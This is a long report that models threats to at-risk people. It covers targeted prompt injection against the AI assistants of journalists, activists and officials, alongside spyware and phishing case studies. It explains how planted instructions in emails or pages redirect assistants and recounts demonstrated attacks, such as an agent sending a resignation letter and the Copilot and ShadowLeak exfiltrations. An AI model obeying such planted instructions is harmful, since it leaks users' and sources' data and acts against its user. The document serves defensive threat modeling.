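# Threat modeling targeted prompt injection against journalists, activists and officials

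## Background: AI assistants, prompt injection and targeted surveillance

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker puts instructions into material that the software will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Some attackers leave such material on the open web for any AI system to read. In targeted prompt injection, the attacker aims at one chosen person's assistant. Targeted attacks most concern people whom a government, a spyware company's client or a hired hacking group already wants to watch, especially journalists, activists and officials.

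### What happens to a request

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model that responds to a user and may read their mail, files or web pages and act for them. Links called connectors let it read or change information in the user's other accounts, such as a mailbox, calendar or cloud drive. OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) names Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, SharePoint and Dropbox among the services ChatGPT can retrieve information from and write back to. Microsoft lists the sources for its Copilot assistant as the user's emails, files, chats and meetings, the web, and anything the user attaches.

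Suppose an editor asks her assistant to summarise the morning's unread mail. The model inside the product is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It does not already contain her mail, so the product fetches the messages through the connector and adds their text to her request. Microsoft's Copilot does this with material from the user's account, a step Microsoft calls grounding. The model receives a single run of text containing the product maker's standing instructions, the editor's request, and the words of everyone who wrote to her that morning. It then produces a summary or, if the product gives it tools, a command to open another file or draft a reply. The product carries out the command, adds the result to the same run of text, and runs the model again.

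The editor does not always have to prompt the assistant herself. OpenAI lets eligible users set up a task that responds to new messages in a connected Gmail account, so a stranger's email can enter the model's input while she is asleep. Assistants may also have a memory feature, which keeps notes about the user for later conversations. OpenAI says that if she has turned memory on, information from connected Google apps may also affect ChatGPT's later answers to her.

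### Why planted instructions can work

An attacker could have sent one of the unread messages and included a passage asking the assistant to find a certain kind of document and send it to an outside address. The editor's request was harmless and she did nothing careless. But the passage is in the same text the model receives with her request, and if the model acts on it, it will send the documents to that address. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes nearly this scenario, with tax documents as the target, and points out that the attacker no longer has to fool the human.

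Developers try to separate user messages from tool output by labeling each in the text the model reads, and they train the model to use tool output in its answer without obeying it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how models represent these labels internally. They built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and trained them on identical passages under different labels so that the probes could learn only the label's effect. They then gave the models text that sounded like a user but was labeled as tool output, and the probes mostly classified it as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This suggests that a label is only one clue to who is speaking, and that the style of the text can outweigh it. Probes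 need access to a model's internals, so this explanation is likely but less directly tested for closed commercial assistants.

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Early discussion mostly pictured a user typing malicious instructions into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) used the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that a third party plants in data the model will later retrieve, and showed that such attacks worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat. They distinguished attacks placed on a web page for a search to retrieve from attacks that someone actively sends, for instance by email. They expected money to be the usual motive for theft through assistants that read mail, and named surveillance as another. Such assistants were mostly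 a prospect in early 2023 but are now an ordinary feature of office software.

Willison still insists on distinguishing jailbreaking from indirect prompt injection, which matters for anyone at risk. Jailbreaking is when users trick a model into saying something its maker forbids, which embarrasses the maker, whereas the victim of indirect prompt injection is the user.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argued in December 2025 that developers cannot fix prompt injection in the way they largely fixed SQL injection. Its author, David C, is a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers largely ended this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately, so that the database engine can never run the data.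 This repair works because databases already treat commands and data as different kinds of thing. A language model has no such built-in distinction, since it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train it to favour some passages or mark others as data, but the underlying mechanism still does not separate the two.

David C therefore prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with wide powers lets someone with few powers use them. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and limit what it can then do.

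He bases this argument on how current models work, and says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way they did SQL injection. The argument does not establish how often attacks succeed, and training can change that rate a great deal. Still, OpenAI reached much the same view that month, despite its commercial interest in promising a fix. It compared prompt injection to online scams, called it unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and said it expected to keep making attacks harder and more expensive.

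Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, go further and doubt that a perfect boundary between instructions and data would be enough. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The statement may be false, but an assistant that ignores all such statements will also ignore true ones, and much office work consists of acting on them. In one experiment, they gave an email assistant a task that only involved reading, along with emails suggesting that an automatic reply was appropriate. Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, replied to 54% of the emails that falsely claimed authority for the reply and 50% of those that claimed none. This small gap does not prove that false claims of authority work, since the model seems to have had trouble working out what its user had allowed, whether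 or not an email made such a claim.

### Three conditions for data theft

If the model cannot be relied on, the system around it has to provide the protection. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the most useful short test. An attacker can steal data through an assistant that has access to private data, takes in content an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, even if the model fully follows the planted instructions.

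A mailbox meets two of this test's three conditions by itself, because it holds private data and anyone who knows the address can add to it. If the assistant can also send mail, it meets all three. Routes for exfiltration, or getting data out, are easy to underestimate because any request to an outside server can carry information, even one that only loads an image. Willison observes that when researchers report such flaws, vendors usually respond by closing the particular route. This protects people who use one product as supplied, but it does much less for someone who has combined tools from different makers, because no single vendor controls the combination.

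David C recommends a related rule, which came out of an exchange between Willison and another programmer. Under this rule, a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do.

The three conditions cover only theft. An assistant that cannot send data out can still delete a file or give a slanted account of a document. Greshake and colleagues listed manipulated summaries among the threats in 2023, and these may do more harm than theft to an official who reads the summary instead of the document.

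### Targeted surveillance

Governments have long spied on reporters, dissidents and each other's officials. In the past fifteen years or so, governments without their own skilled hackers have become able to do this with mercenary spyware, which is surveillance software for phones and computers that private companies sell to governments. The best-known products are Pegasus, Graphite and Predator. Once installed on a phone, the spyware can typically read messages, copy files, track the owner's location and switch on the microphone. Encrypted messaging apps then offer little protection, because the spyware reads messages on the device itself, where they are not encrypted.

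An operator first has to get the spyware onto the target's device. In a one-click attack, the victim has to open a link or a file. A zero-click attack needs no action by the victim and usually exploits a flaw in software that handles incoming messages automatically. Such flaws are scarce and expensive, and each use risks exposing them, so operators have reason to save them for high-priority targets.

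Many attackers use phishing, which is cheaper than exploiting a rare software flaw. They send deceptive messages to obtain a password or get someone to open a harmful file. In spear phishing, the attacker writes for one person, often after studying their work and contacts, and the message may look like a conference invitation or a note from a colleague. Hired hacking groups and state agencies both rely on spear phishing, which requires only a plausible message and some patience.

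Attackers target journalists largely because of their sources, and activists because of their networks. Officials have information about negotiations, appointments and investigations that other governments and private litigants would pay for. In each case, the harm may fall on someone other than the target. For example, a source in another country can be imprisoned because their name appears in a reporter's inbox.

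An assistant with connectors gives access to some of what spyware collects, namely mail, documents, calendar and contacts, but usually not to a live microphone or messages in a separate encrypted app. When a user asks for a summary, the model can read a hostile email that the user never opened, and an automatic task can lead it to do so without any request. Joint guidance from six security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of phishing emails that carry instructions for an agent that monitors the mail. Preparing such emails involves much of the same work as spear phishing.

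### Threat models and grades of evidence

A threat model sets out what someone needs to protect, from whom, how that adversary could reach it, what harm would follow, and what would make that harm less likely or less severe. A reporter who covers corruption, for example, might need to protect one source's name in a two-year-old email thread. The adversary might be a ministry that has a spyware licence and hires phishers, and it might reach the thread through a message that her assistant summarises. The harm would be the source's arrest. She could reduce the risk by not giving the assistant access to that mailbox. If the adversary were an ordinary fraudster instead, nearly every other part of the model would change, including whether the old thread is worth the effort of attacking.

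The six agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which rules out handling a mailbox that contains correspondence with sources. In *Fooling a chatbot into breaking its rules is easier than you think*, a Freedom of the Press Foundation newsletter for journalists, Martin Shelton calls the weakness an unsolved problem and urges newsrooms to decide what they will and will not connect to AI tools.

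The weight each route deserves depends on the evidence for it, and experts are more concerned about prompt injection than recorded cases would suggest. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, again ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop prompt injection, so that few cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few people were attempting such attacks. Four grades of evidence help to distinguish such claims.

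An attack is **forensically confirmed** when examiners find traces of it on a victim's device or in an account's records. In 2025 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, forensically confirmed that Graphite had infected journalists' iPhones.

**Observed in use** means that someone recorded a real attempt outside a test but did not establish that it harmed anyone. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes one from early December. The Chinese company's command-line tool answered some queries with text instructing AI agents to hand over the user's login name, network address and the agent's instructions. Alibaba Cloud acknowledged the practice, called it a countermeasure against automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no sign that any agent complied, and the text targeted suspicious traffic rather than a named person.

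**Demonstrated by researchers** means that the attack worked in a test. OpenAI built an automated attacker that planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser sent the chief executive a letter of resignation. The automated attacker had access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders do not, so the test shows that the attack was possible but gives little evidence of how likely an outsider would be to succeed. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that the automated attacker had found.

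**Inferred** means that the claim rests on reasoning from other evidence. Google searched an archive of the public web for planted instructions and found only a few that aimed at stealing data, none of them advanced. Malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication. That forecast is an inference from the observed counts, the falling cost of attacks and the growing powers of assistants.

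## Profile the adversaries from the forensic record

Anyone willing to attack one reporter's AI assistant has probably considered attacking her phone and email first. A few organisations, chiefly the Citizen Lab, Amnesty International's Security Lab and the digital-rights group Access Now, have spent years investigating who carries out phone and email attacks and what resources the attackers have. Their evidence comes from devices and online accounts, so applying it to AI assistants takes some care.

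### How examiners confirm a case

A case usually begins when someone receives an odd message, or a warning from Apple or Google that a state appears to have targeted them. An examiner copies logs and other records from the phone and searches them for traces like those left by known infections. Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* gives an example from the iPhone of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist who was a Member of the European Parliament until 2024. At 10:16 on 21 October 2022, HomeKit, Apple's software for household devices, looked up an email address that Citizen Lab knew from another Pegasus campaign. Two minutes later, a Pegasus process used mobile data. Citizen Lab concluded that a zero-click attack had infected the phone at that point.

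Other traces are cruder, such as the two that Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) describes on the iPhone of Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek investigative journalist. Both were programs with the names of real Apple processes, but they ran from a temporary folder that Apple's processes never use. Citizen Lab had found the same two programs on an infected iPhone in Egypt.

Researchers can usually identify spyware from the traces it leaves on a phone, but seldom the government using it, and sometimes they have no infection to examine. They therefore also track the servers that deliver spyware, which behave in recognisable ways. In the summer of 2025, a human rights lawyer from Balochistan, Pakistan, received a WhatsApp link from an unknown number. Amnesty attributed it to Predator based on how the server behaved and the form of the one-time link. This was the first reported evidence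 of Predator in the country.

Outsiders can rarely check such attributions against a vendor's own files. In December 2025, Inside Story, Haaretz and WAV Research Collective, with Amnesty as technical partner, published the Intellexa Leaks, a set of internal documents and training videos from the company that makes Predator. One video showed two web domains imitating Kazakh news sites, both of which Amnesty had already listed as Predator domains. An internal page from 2020 listed file names and settings that also appeared in the Predator samples Citizen Lab had recovered while investigating attacks on Egyptians. The company bought seven licences for a remote-access program in June 2021, and Amnesty's mapping of servers that September found seven likely customers. That last match could be luck, since one licence need not mean one customer, but the matching domains and file names are hard to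 explain as coincidence. These laboratories are probably right when they report an infection, though the leak doesn't help estimate how many infections they miss.

Court records are another source, because prosecutors sometimes describe their own methods. According to Citizen Lab, a document Russian authorities prepared for the prosecution of the activist Andrey Pivovarov confirms that they extracted data from his phone with tools from Cellebrite, an Israeli forensics company.

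A company's threat notification is strong evidence, but weaker than any of these. Citizen Lab advises anyone who gets one from Apple to treat the phone as infected. But Apple does not show outsiders its evidence, and a notification means only that someone was targeted, so the attack may have failed. An attack with a notification but no forensic finding counts as observed in use.

### What the record leaves out

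Kouloglou asked for an examination only in May 2026, three and a half years after the first infection. Outsiders would not know of it if he hadn't asked, and Citizen Lab cannot say whether attackers also infected other members of his committee or their staff. Examiners see only people who come forward, and those are mostly people who know that such help exists. The forensic record therefore over-represents journalists and activists with links to digital-rights groups. An official may instead go to her own institution's security staff, who have less reason to publish.

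Amnesty's Security Lab wrote in 2021 that it could recover far more traces from iPhones than from ordinary Android phones. Even iPhone records are incomplete, though. In Kouloglou's case, Citizen Lab says there may have been other infections it could not see.

Careful attackers widen the gap. The internal Intellexa page describes a "guard" module that deletes Predator under preset conditions, before an investigator can find it, and then reports the reason to the operator. Predator also held back uploads depending on battery level and network type, so that the owner would not notice unusual power or data use. Each customer was to have separate encryption keys, so that a breach of one would not expose the others. These details date from July 2020, and later versions are presumably harder to find. The published cases therefore over-represent older tools and less careful operators.

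These biases matter more for assistants than for phones because most assistants run on their makers' servers. An attack would leave its main traces there, where independent examiners cannot look. A lack of forensically confirmed attacks on assistants is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a clean phone would be.

### A parliamentarian under surveillance

Kouloglou was a substitute member of the PEGA committee, which the European Parliament set up in March 2022 to investigate Pegasus and similar spyware. Attackers infected his phone with Pegasus on or around 21 October 2022 and again on 6 and 7 March 2023. In October, members were exchanging drafts of the committee's first report by text message and email, and planning visits to Greece and Cyprus. In March, they were arguing over the final text. Pegasus would have given its operator access to all of this, and potentially to the phone's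 microphone. On the day of the first infection, Kouloglou was in hospital for surgery, and Koukakis, himself a victim of Predator, visited him.

The dates are weak evidence that the operator chose them deliberately, because the committee had a hearing, a draft or a trip in nearly every month of its existence, and almost any date would have fallen close to one of these. The target's identity is stronger evidence of political targeting.

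Citizen Lab does not name a government. It found no sign that Greece was responsible, and knows of no evidence that Greece has ever used Pegasus. The email address in the HomeKit record had also appeared in attacks on Russian- and Belarusian-speaking journalists and activists living in Europe. Citizen Lab believes each address belonged to a single operator, which would make one government responsible for both sets of attacks. It cannot say whether the same operator carried out the second infection. The phone was infected in Greece and Belgium, so the customer probably had a licence covering several European Union countries.

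Apple sent Kouloglou a warning on 2 March 2023, four days before the second infection, and two more later, but he does not recall seeing any of them. His phone was running iOS 15.5 at the time of both infections. By the second, Apple had released versions that Citizen Lab believes fixed the flaws the attackers used.

### The Serbian wave of 2026

The Serbian cases concern a whole political movement. Students came to lead the protests that began in November 2024, after a railway station canopy in Novi Sad collapsed and killed 16 people. In August 2026, twelve people contacted the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, after Apple warned them of a spyware attack. Vicens (2026) reports that Apple sent warnings to people in 110 countries that month.

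SHARE Foundation's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026) counts at least 14 people targeted since the beginning of the year, including students, activists, an opposition member of parliament and a local councillor. The count combines evidence of different strength:

- Citizen Lab confirmed Pegasus on the iPhone of one student who had received Apple's warning.
- Eleven others had Apple's warning but no published forensic finding.
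- SHARE found a new version of NoviSpy, a spyware program for Android phones, on two more devices. Amnesty confirmed one of these infections.

Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) describes all 14 as recipients of Apple's warnings. SHARE handled the cases and gives the breakdown, so its figure of twelve is safer to use. Forensic examiners had confirmed three infections by early September.

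The list grew to at least 15 in October, according to *Two more Serbian opposition figures targeted with spyware, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026). Citizen Lab confirmed Pegasus on the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade, who had refused to help the government act against protesting students. Apple had also warned Rade Bajić, a prosecutor who had investigated alleged corruption in a property deal involving Jared Kushner, the US president's son-in-law. Citizen Lab was still examining Bajić's phone. Bajić said his work on the case was the only reason for the attack.

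No one has proved which agency ran Pegasus in these cases. NSO sells it only to governments, and the victims all opposed or investigated the Serbian government, so a Serbian agency is the obvious suspect. Serbian authorities have denied earlier accusations of this kind, according to Associated Press' *Serbian rector's phone was infected with spyware during student protests, group says* (2026). The evidence linking NoviSpy to a Serbian agency is more direct. When Amnesty first exposed NoviSpy in December 2024, researchers found that it sent stolen data to a server whose address belonged to Serbia's Security Information Agency.

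### State services with their own hackers

Attackers build their capabilities, buy them or hire someone who has them. One government may do all three. Serbia's police and intelligence services, for example, appear to have used NoviSpy, Pegasus and Cellebrite's tools against the same movement.

A security service with its own hackers pays their salaries whether or not they attack a particular person, so adding a target costs it little. These services keep their budgets secret, and their skill varies widely. NoviSpy's operators need the victim's phone in hand to install it, whereas Pegasus can be installed remotely, but police can supply the phone. The Serbian student whose infection Amnesty confirmed had his phone taken by police when they brought him in for questioning.

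Exposure has not stopped this kind of adversary. After Amnesty published its findings on NoviSpy, someone wrote a replacement. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty's Security Lab, says the new tool does much the same thing but is newly built and specifically designed to avoid detection. Criminal complaints over the first version are still pending in the Serbian courts. A service that controls the police and has little to fear from prosecutors can replace the tools that researchers expose.

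The more skilled services put much of their effort into researching their targets, and some now use AI for it. Google reported in January 2025 that APT42, an Iranian state-backed group known for patient phishing, had used Gemini to research individual policy and defence experts and to prepare phishing material. APT42 accounted for more than 30% of the Gemini use that Google traced to Iranian state hackers. In February 2026, Google added that the group had used Gemini to search for official email addresses and had given it a target's biography, asking for a persona or scenario likely to get a reply.

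This is good evidence that state hackers use AI for target research, since Google could see the requests. It does not show that the resulting messages worked better than APT42's earlier ones, and Google sees only its own product and the accounts it can attribute. AI most likely lets a small team approach more targets, because a model can do in minutes the reading about one professor that used to take a week.

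### Governments that buy from vendors

A government without such a team can buy the work of one. An Intellexa offer that leaked in 2022 asked €8 million for a system that could keep ten phones infected at once. At the 2025 trial of WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO, an NSO executive testified that between 2018 and 2020 European governments had paid about $7 million to hack up to 15 phones at a time, plus $1 million to $2 million to hack phones abroad. The $7 million comes to roughly $470,000 per simultaneous target. The cost per victim is lower because a customer can replace old targets with new ones, but the limit still forces it to choose whom to target.

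Most of the money goes towards phone flaws that the manufacturer has not yet fixed. By Google's count, Intellexa has exploited 15 such flaws since 2021, out of about 70 that Google's threat analysts have documented across all attackers. Amnesty concludes that Intellexa kept up its supply of new flaws through years of lawsuits, sanctions and bad publicity.

Old flaws also keep some of their value to attackers, because some targets don't update their phones. Kouloglou's outdated phone is one example, and the Serbian student's may be another. Citizen Lab believes that Apple had closed the flaw used against the student by iOS 18.4.1. Apple released that version in April 2025, well before the infection of December 2025 and January 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* (2026) also notes. If Citizen Lab is right, an update would have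 stopped this attack. When the maker of a hosted assistant finds a weakness, by contrast, it can change the model or the software around it for every user on the same day, so no one is left on an old version because they didn't update.

The customer also buys the vendor's skill. In a training video from mid-2023, an Intellexa instructor uses TeamViewer, an ordinary remote-support program, to connect to a customer's working Predator system. The program's window shows at least ten customers under code names such as Eagle and Falcon. When a colleague asks whether this is a test system, the instructor answers that it is a live "customer environment". The logs on screen show a failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, along with the target's internet address and the phone's software version.

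Amnesty found that Intellexa staff could also reach the login page of the dashboard where the customer chose targets and viewed stolen data. It does not infer that Intellexa had such access to every customer or at all times. NSO told the European Data Protection Supervisor in 2023 that it does not operate Pegasus or see the data collected. In response to the leak, Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, said through a lawyer that he had committed no crime and had not operated any cyber system in Greece or anywhere else. For someone at risk, vendor access means that an unskilled police force may have experts behind it who can see why an attack failed, and that a foreign company may be able to read what the police have stolen.

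Vendors also sell tools that exploit a government's influence over telecom companies. Predator relies almost entirely on one-click attacks, and a target who finds a link suspicious may pass it to a forensic laboratory. Intellexa therefore offered two systems, Mars and Jupiter, that insert the infection link into the target's web browsing. They work only with the help of the target's internet provider or mobile operator, which a government can often obtain. The spread of encrypted web connections has made this harder, and vendors have been moving towards other routes, including targeted advertisements.

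Customers of this sort can be very patient, and they tolerate exposure of themselves much better than exposure of the tool. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) reports that two journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network received Pegasus links, the third time in two years that Amnesty's laboratory had found Pegasus in use against civil society there. More cases followed in 2026. Intellexa's customers have also persisted. Recorded Future, a security company, assessed that Kazakhstan was still using Predator until at least August 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*. *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* (Vögele, 2025) found continuing activity in several countries, including Iraq, on servers that Intellexa had rearranged.

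On the day of the leaks, Google announced warnings to several hundred accounts in countries including Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Angola and Egypt. Two months later, Amnesty International's *Angola* (2026) reported that Predator had infected the phone of a prominent journalist in Angola. Several hundred accounts across many countries is few by the standards of ordinary cybercrime, but it is about what one would expect when each customer can watch only ten or twenty phones at a time.

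### What exposure has cost NSO

WhatsApp's case against NSO is the best test of whether exposure hurts a vendor. WhatsApp sued on 29 October 2019, after NSO's customers had used WhatsApp to attack about 1,400 people. NSO argued that it shared the immunity of the governments it worked for. Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group* reports that an appeals court rejected this argument in 2021 and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place in 2023. According to Davis Polk, the law firm that represented WhatsApp, NSO then resisted handing over the Pegasus code, claiming it was a state secret, and lost that dispute too.

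The district court found NSO liable in late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*, a jury awarded $167.3 million in punitive damages in 2025, and that October Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the award to about $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. In December 2025 she refused to suspend the injunction during NSO's appeal. The final judgment was $4,447,190, less than the price of one licence at the rate given in the trial. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, when NSO filed a further brief, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026).

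In June 2026 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, saying it had disrupted new one-click phishing attempts linked to NSO. The evidence came from one Meta engineer, who had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with technical signatures that Meta associated with NSO's testing (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Meta would not explain in detail how he had found them, because NSO could have used the explanation to avoid detection. On 16 October Judge Hamilton refused the request, ruling that the evidence was not "clear and convincing" and that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" in withholding detail. Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because of a similar worry about disclosure.

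The ruling does not settle whether NSO broke the injunction. It also shows another gap in the public record, since the companies best able to observe these attacks have good reasons to keep much of their evidence private, as will the makers of AI assistants.

### Hack-for-hire groups

Hired hackers can collect much of what spyware would, at a lower price, and the client can blame someone else. In April 2026, Access Now, the Lebanese group SMEX and the security company Lookout described a campaign against journalists in the Middle East. Two of the targets, Mostafa Al-A'sar and Ahmed Eltantawy, are prominent Egyptian critics of the government. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Egyptian, Lebanese journalists targeted in cyber attacks* (2026) says the attackers targeted their Apple, Microsoft and Google accounts. Access Now's *Espionage for repression* dates the attacks on the two men to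 2023 and 2024. A Lebanese journalist faced a similar attack in 2025, probably by the same group.

Lookout judged that this was "most likely" a hack-for-hire operation with ties to Bitter, a suspected South Asian espionage group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Middle East Hack-for-Hire Operation Traced to South Asian Cyber Espionage Group* reports that Bitter has been active since at least 2013, mostly against government, energy and engineering organisations in countries such as Pakistan and China. CyberScoop's *Hack-for-hire spyware campaign targets journalists in Middle East, North Africa* mentions suspected connections to the Indian government. No contract or payment is publicly known. The hack-for-hire conclusion is an inference from the operation's technical links to Bitter and its choice of victims, who are of more obvious interest to the Egyptian government than to anyone in South Asia.

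Access Now could not say with confidence which government was behind the attacks, though at least one attempt appears to have come from Egypt. Clients pay partly for attacks that are hard to trace. The hackers lose little when researchers expose them, because they can start again with new domains and accounts.

The attackers were moderately skilled. They impersonated people and services that the targets trusted, and some of their attacks used ProSpy, Android spyware that poses as a messaging app. They made up for their limited skill with persistence, in a campaign that lasted at least two years. Their fees are not public, but Marwa Fatafta of Access Now calls spear phishing "often a cheaper alternative or a complementary tool to spyware", as quoted in Scoop's *Hack-for-Hire*.

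A phishing group that takes over a target's Google or Microsoft account can read the same mail and files as an assistant connected to that account. The group does not need prompt injection while passwords remain easy to steal. It would have more reason to try prompt injection if its targets protected their accounts well and then connected an assistant to them.

### Police who take the phone

The simplest method in the record is to arrest someone and copy the contents of their phone. Citizen Lab's *From Protest to Peril* (January 2026) examined how Jordanian authorities did this with Cellebrite's tools, which can often get past a phone's lock. Between January 2024 and June 2025, Citizen Lab analysed three iPhones and one Android phone that the authorities had seized from activists and later returned. It also obtained three court records that included police technical reports. It concluded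 with high confidence that the authorities had used Cellebrite's tools in all seven cases, and it knows of dozens more.

Two of the iPhones had records of connecting to a computer whose identifying numbers also appear in software that Cellebrite has digitally signed. The third iPhone had a crash record from a Cellebrite process for guessing passcodes. On the Android phone, someone had installed an app with a Cellebrite name the day after the seizure and deleted it shortly afterwards.

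One student organiser refused to give interrogators the passcode, so they unlocked the iPhone by holding it up to the student's face. When the student collected the phone after leaving prison, the passcode was on tape stuck to the back. Citizen Lab could not determine how the police had learned it. The phone had restarted a day before the extraction, which should have made the extraction harder, because much of a phone's data stays encrypted after a restart until someone enters the passcode. For this reason, iPhones have since late 2024 restarted by themselves after three days without use.

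Attackers had also used Pegasus heavily in Jordan, with 39 publicly identified cases between 2019 and 2023. Seizing a phone costs far less than using Pegasus and takes little skill, but the owner knows about it, so it suits a government that wants evidence for a prosecution or does not mind frightening people. The Android phone's owner, a human rights defender, was convicted over posts on X and fined 5,000 dinars, about $7,000.

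Other countries have done the same. Citizen Lab found with high confidence that someone used Cellebrite's technology on the Kenyan activist Boniface Mwangi's phone in July 2025, while he did not have it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the phone no longer asked for a password when he got it back. Russian authorities were able to keep using Cellebrite's products after the company cancelled its contracts in Russia because the main functions work offline.

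### Which capabilities carry over to AI assistants

Money gives attackers less of an advantage against an assistant than against a phone. NSO's clients pay millions for a way around a phone's defences, but an attacker who plants instructions for an assistant does not need one. A rich government therefore has less of an advantage over a hired phishing group, and patience and knowledge of the target, which both have, matter more. This is an inference from how the two kinds of attack work, and no published case has tested it.

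The table gives separate grades where the evidence for a capability is better than the evidence that it carries over.

| Capability | Carries over? | Reason | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Partly | It pays for staff and testing, but an attacker does not need a licence costing millions to send text to an assistant. | Inferred |
| Bought flaws | Partly | A weakness in a hosted assistant lasts only until the provider changes the system for everyone. Phones can stay unpatched for months. | Use against phones: forensically confirmed. Carry-over: inferred |
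| Target research | Fully | Knowledge of a person's work and contacts helps an attacker write a message that fits her mailbox, whether she or her assistant reads it. | Research with AI: observed in use. Carry-over: inferred |
| Network position | Not | Mars and Jupiter tamper with the target's own browsing. A hosted assistant fetches mail and pages from its provider's servers, over encrypted connections. | Inferred |
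| Patience | Fully | A mailbox accepts new messages every day, so an attacker who fails can try again, as the Bitter-linked group did with people. | Repeated phishing: observed in use. Carry-over: inferred |
| Physical access | Fully | Whoever holds the unlocked phone can open the assistant's app and read its history, with no need for prompt injection. | Extraction of phones: forensically confirmed. Assistant data: inferred |

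## Compare lures and delivery routes

An attacker who has studied a target still needs a lure, a message, invitation or document that gets the attacker's material in front of the target or her AI assistant. Phishing groups and spyware operators have used personal correspondence, calendar invitations, messages that need no click, and web advertising. Researchers have redirected AI assistants with emails, invitations and phone notifications, which are similar enough to the surveillance cases to compare. The comparison for advertising is mostly inference. The AI findings below are all graded "demonstrated by researchers". Vendors have fixed every flaw involved, though researchers soon bypassed some of the fixes.

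### Tailored correspondence

On 22 May 2025, Keir Giles, an expert on the Russian military at the British policy institute Chatham House, received an email from someone claiming to be Claudie S. Weber of the US State Department. It invited him to a consultation, a common request in his line of work. Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak (2025), in *Same Sea, New Phish*, found no evidence that Weber exists. The sender used a Gmail account but copied in four State Department addresses, one of them in Weber's name. The attacker probably invented all four so that Giles would assume a real official would object if anything were wrong.

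Giles and the attacker exchanged at least ten rounds of messages over several weeks. When Giles said the date might not suit him, the attacker did not press him and suggested setting up his access to a department platform for future use. A PDF with official-looking markings gave setup instructions that actually led him to create app-specific passwords. These codes let an older mail program into an account without the usual second login step. Giles first created one for an account that the attacker apparently did not want, and had trouble with the others. The attacker then offered technical help and asked for screenshots "from both your work and personal accounts". Giles eventually sent passwords for several accounts.

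Google later spotted the attack, locked the accounts and disabled the attacker's address. Giles found a suspicious 4 June login attempt in his account records, so the case counts as forensically confirmed.

Google's threat analysts call the group UNC6293. Roncone and Shields (2025), in *What's in an ASP?*, judge that the Russian state probably sponsors it and link it, with low confidence, to APT29, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. UNC6293 approached prominent academics and critics of Russia from at least April to early June 2025. After Google and Citizen Lab published their findings, the group opened new accounts with names like the old ones and wrote again to people who had answered the first time.

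Emails have also redirected assistants in tests. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that a researcher found in February 2024. A phishing email could make Copilot look up sensitive information in the user's inbox and attach it to a link in its answer. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

The following year, the security company Radware found a flaw, which it named ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that works through long research tasks without supervision. The tested agent had access to a Gmail account and the web, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A crafted email could make the agent search the inbox for sensitive data and send what it found to the attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and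 her employer's monitoring tools might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims. Both findings show that the attack could work, but not how often it would have succeeded.

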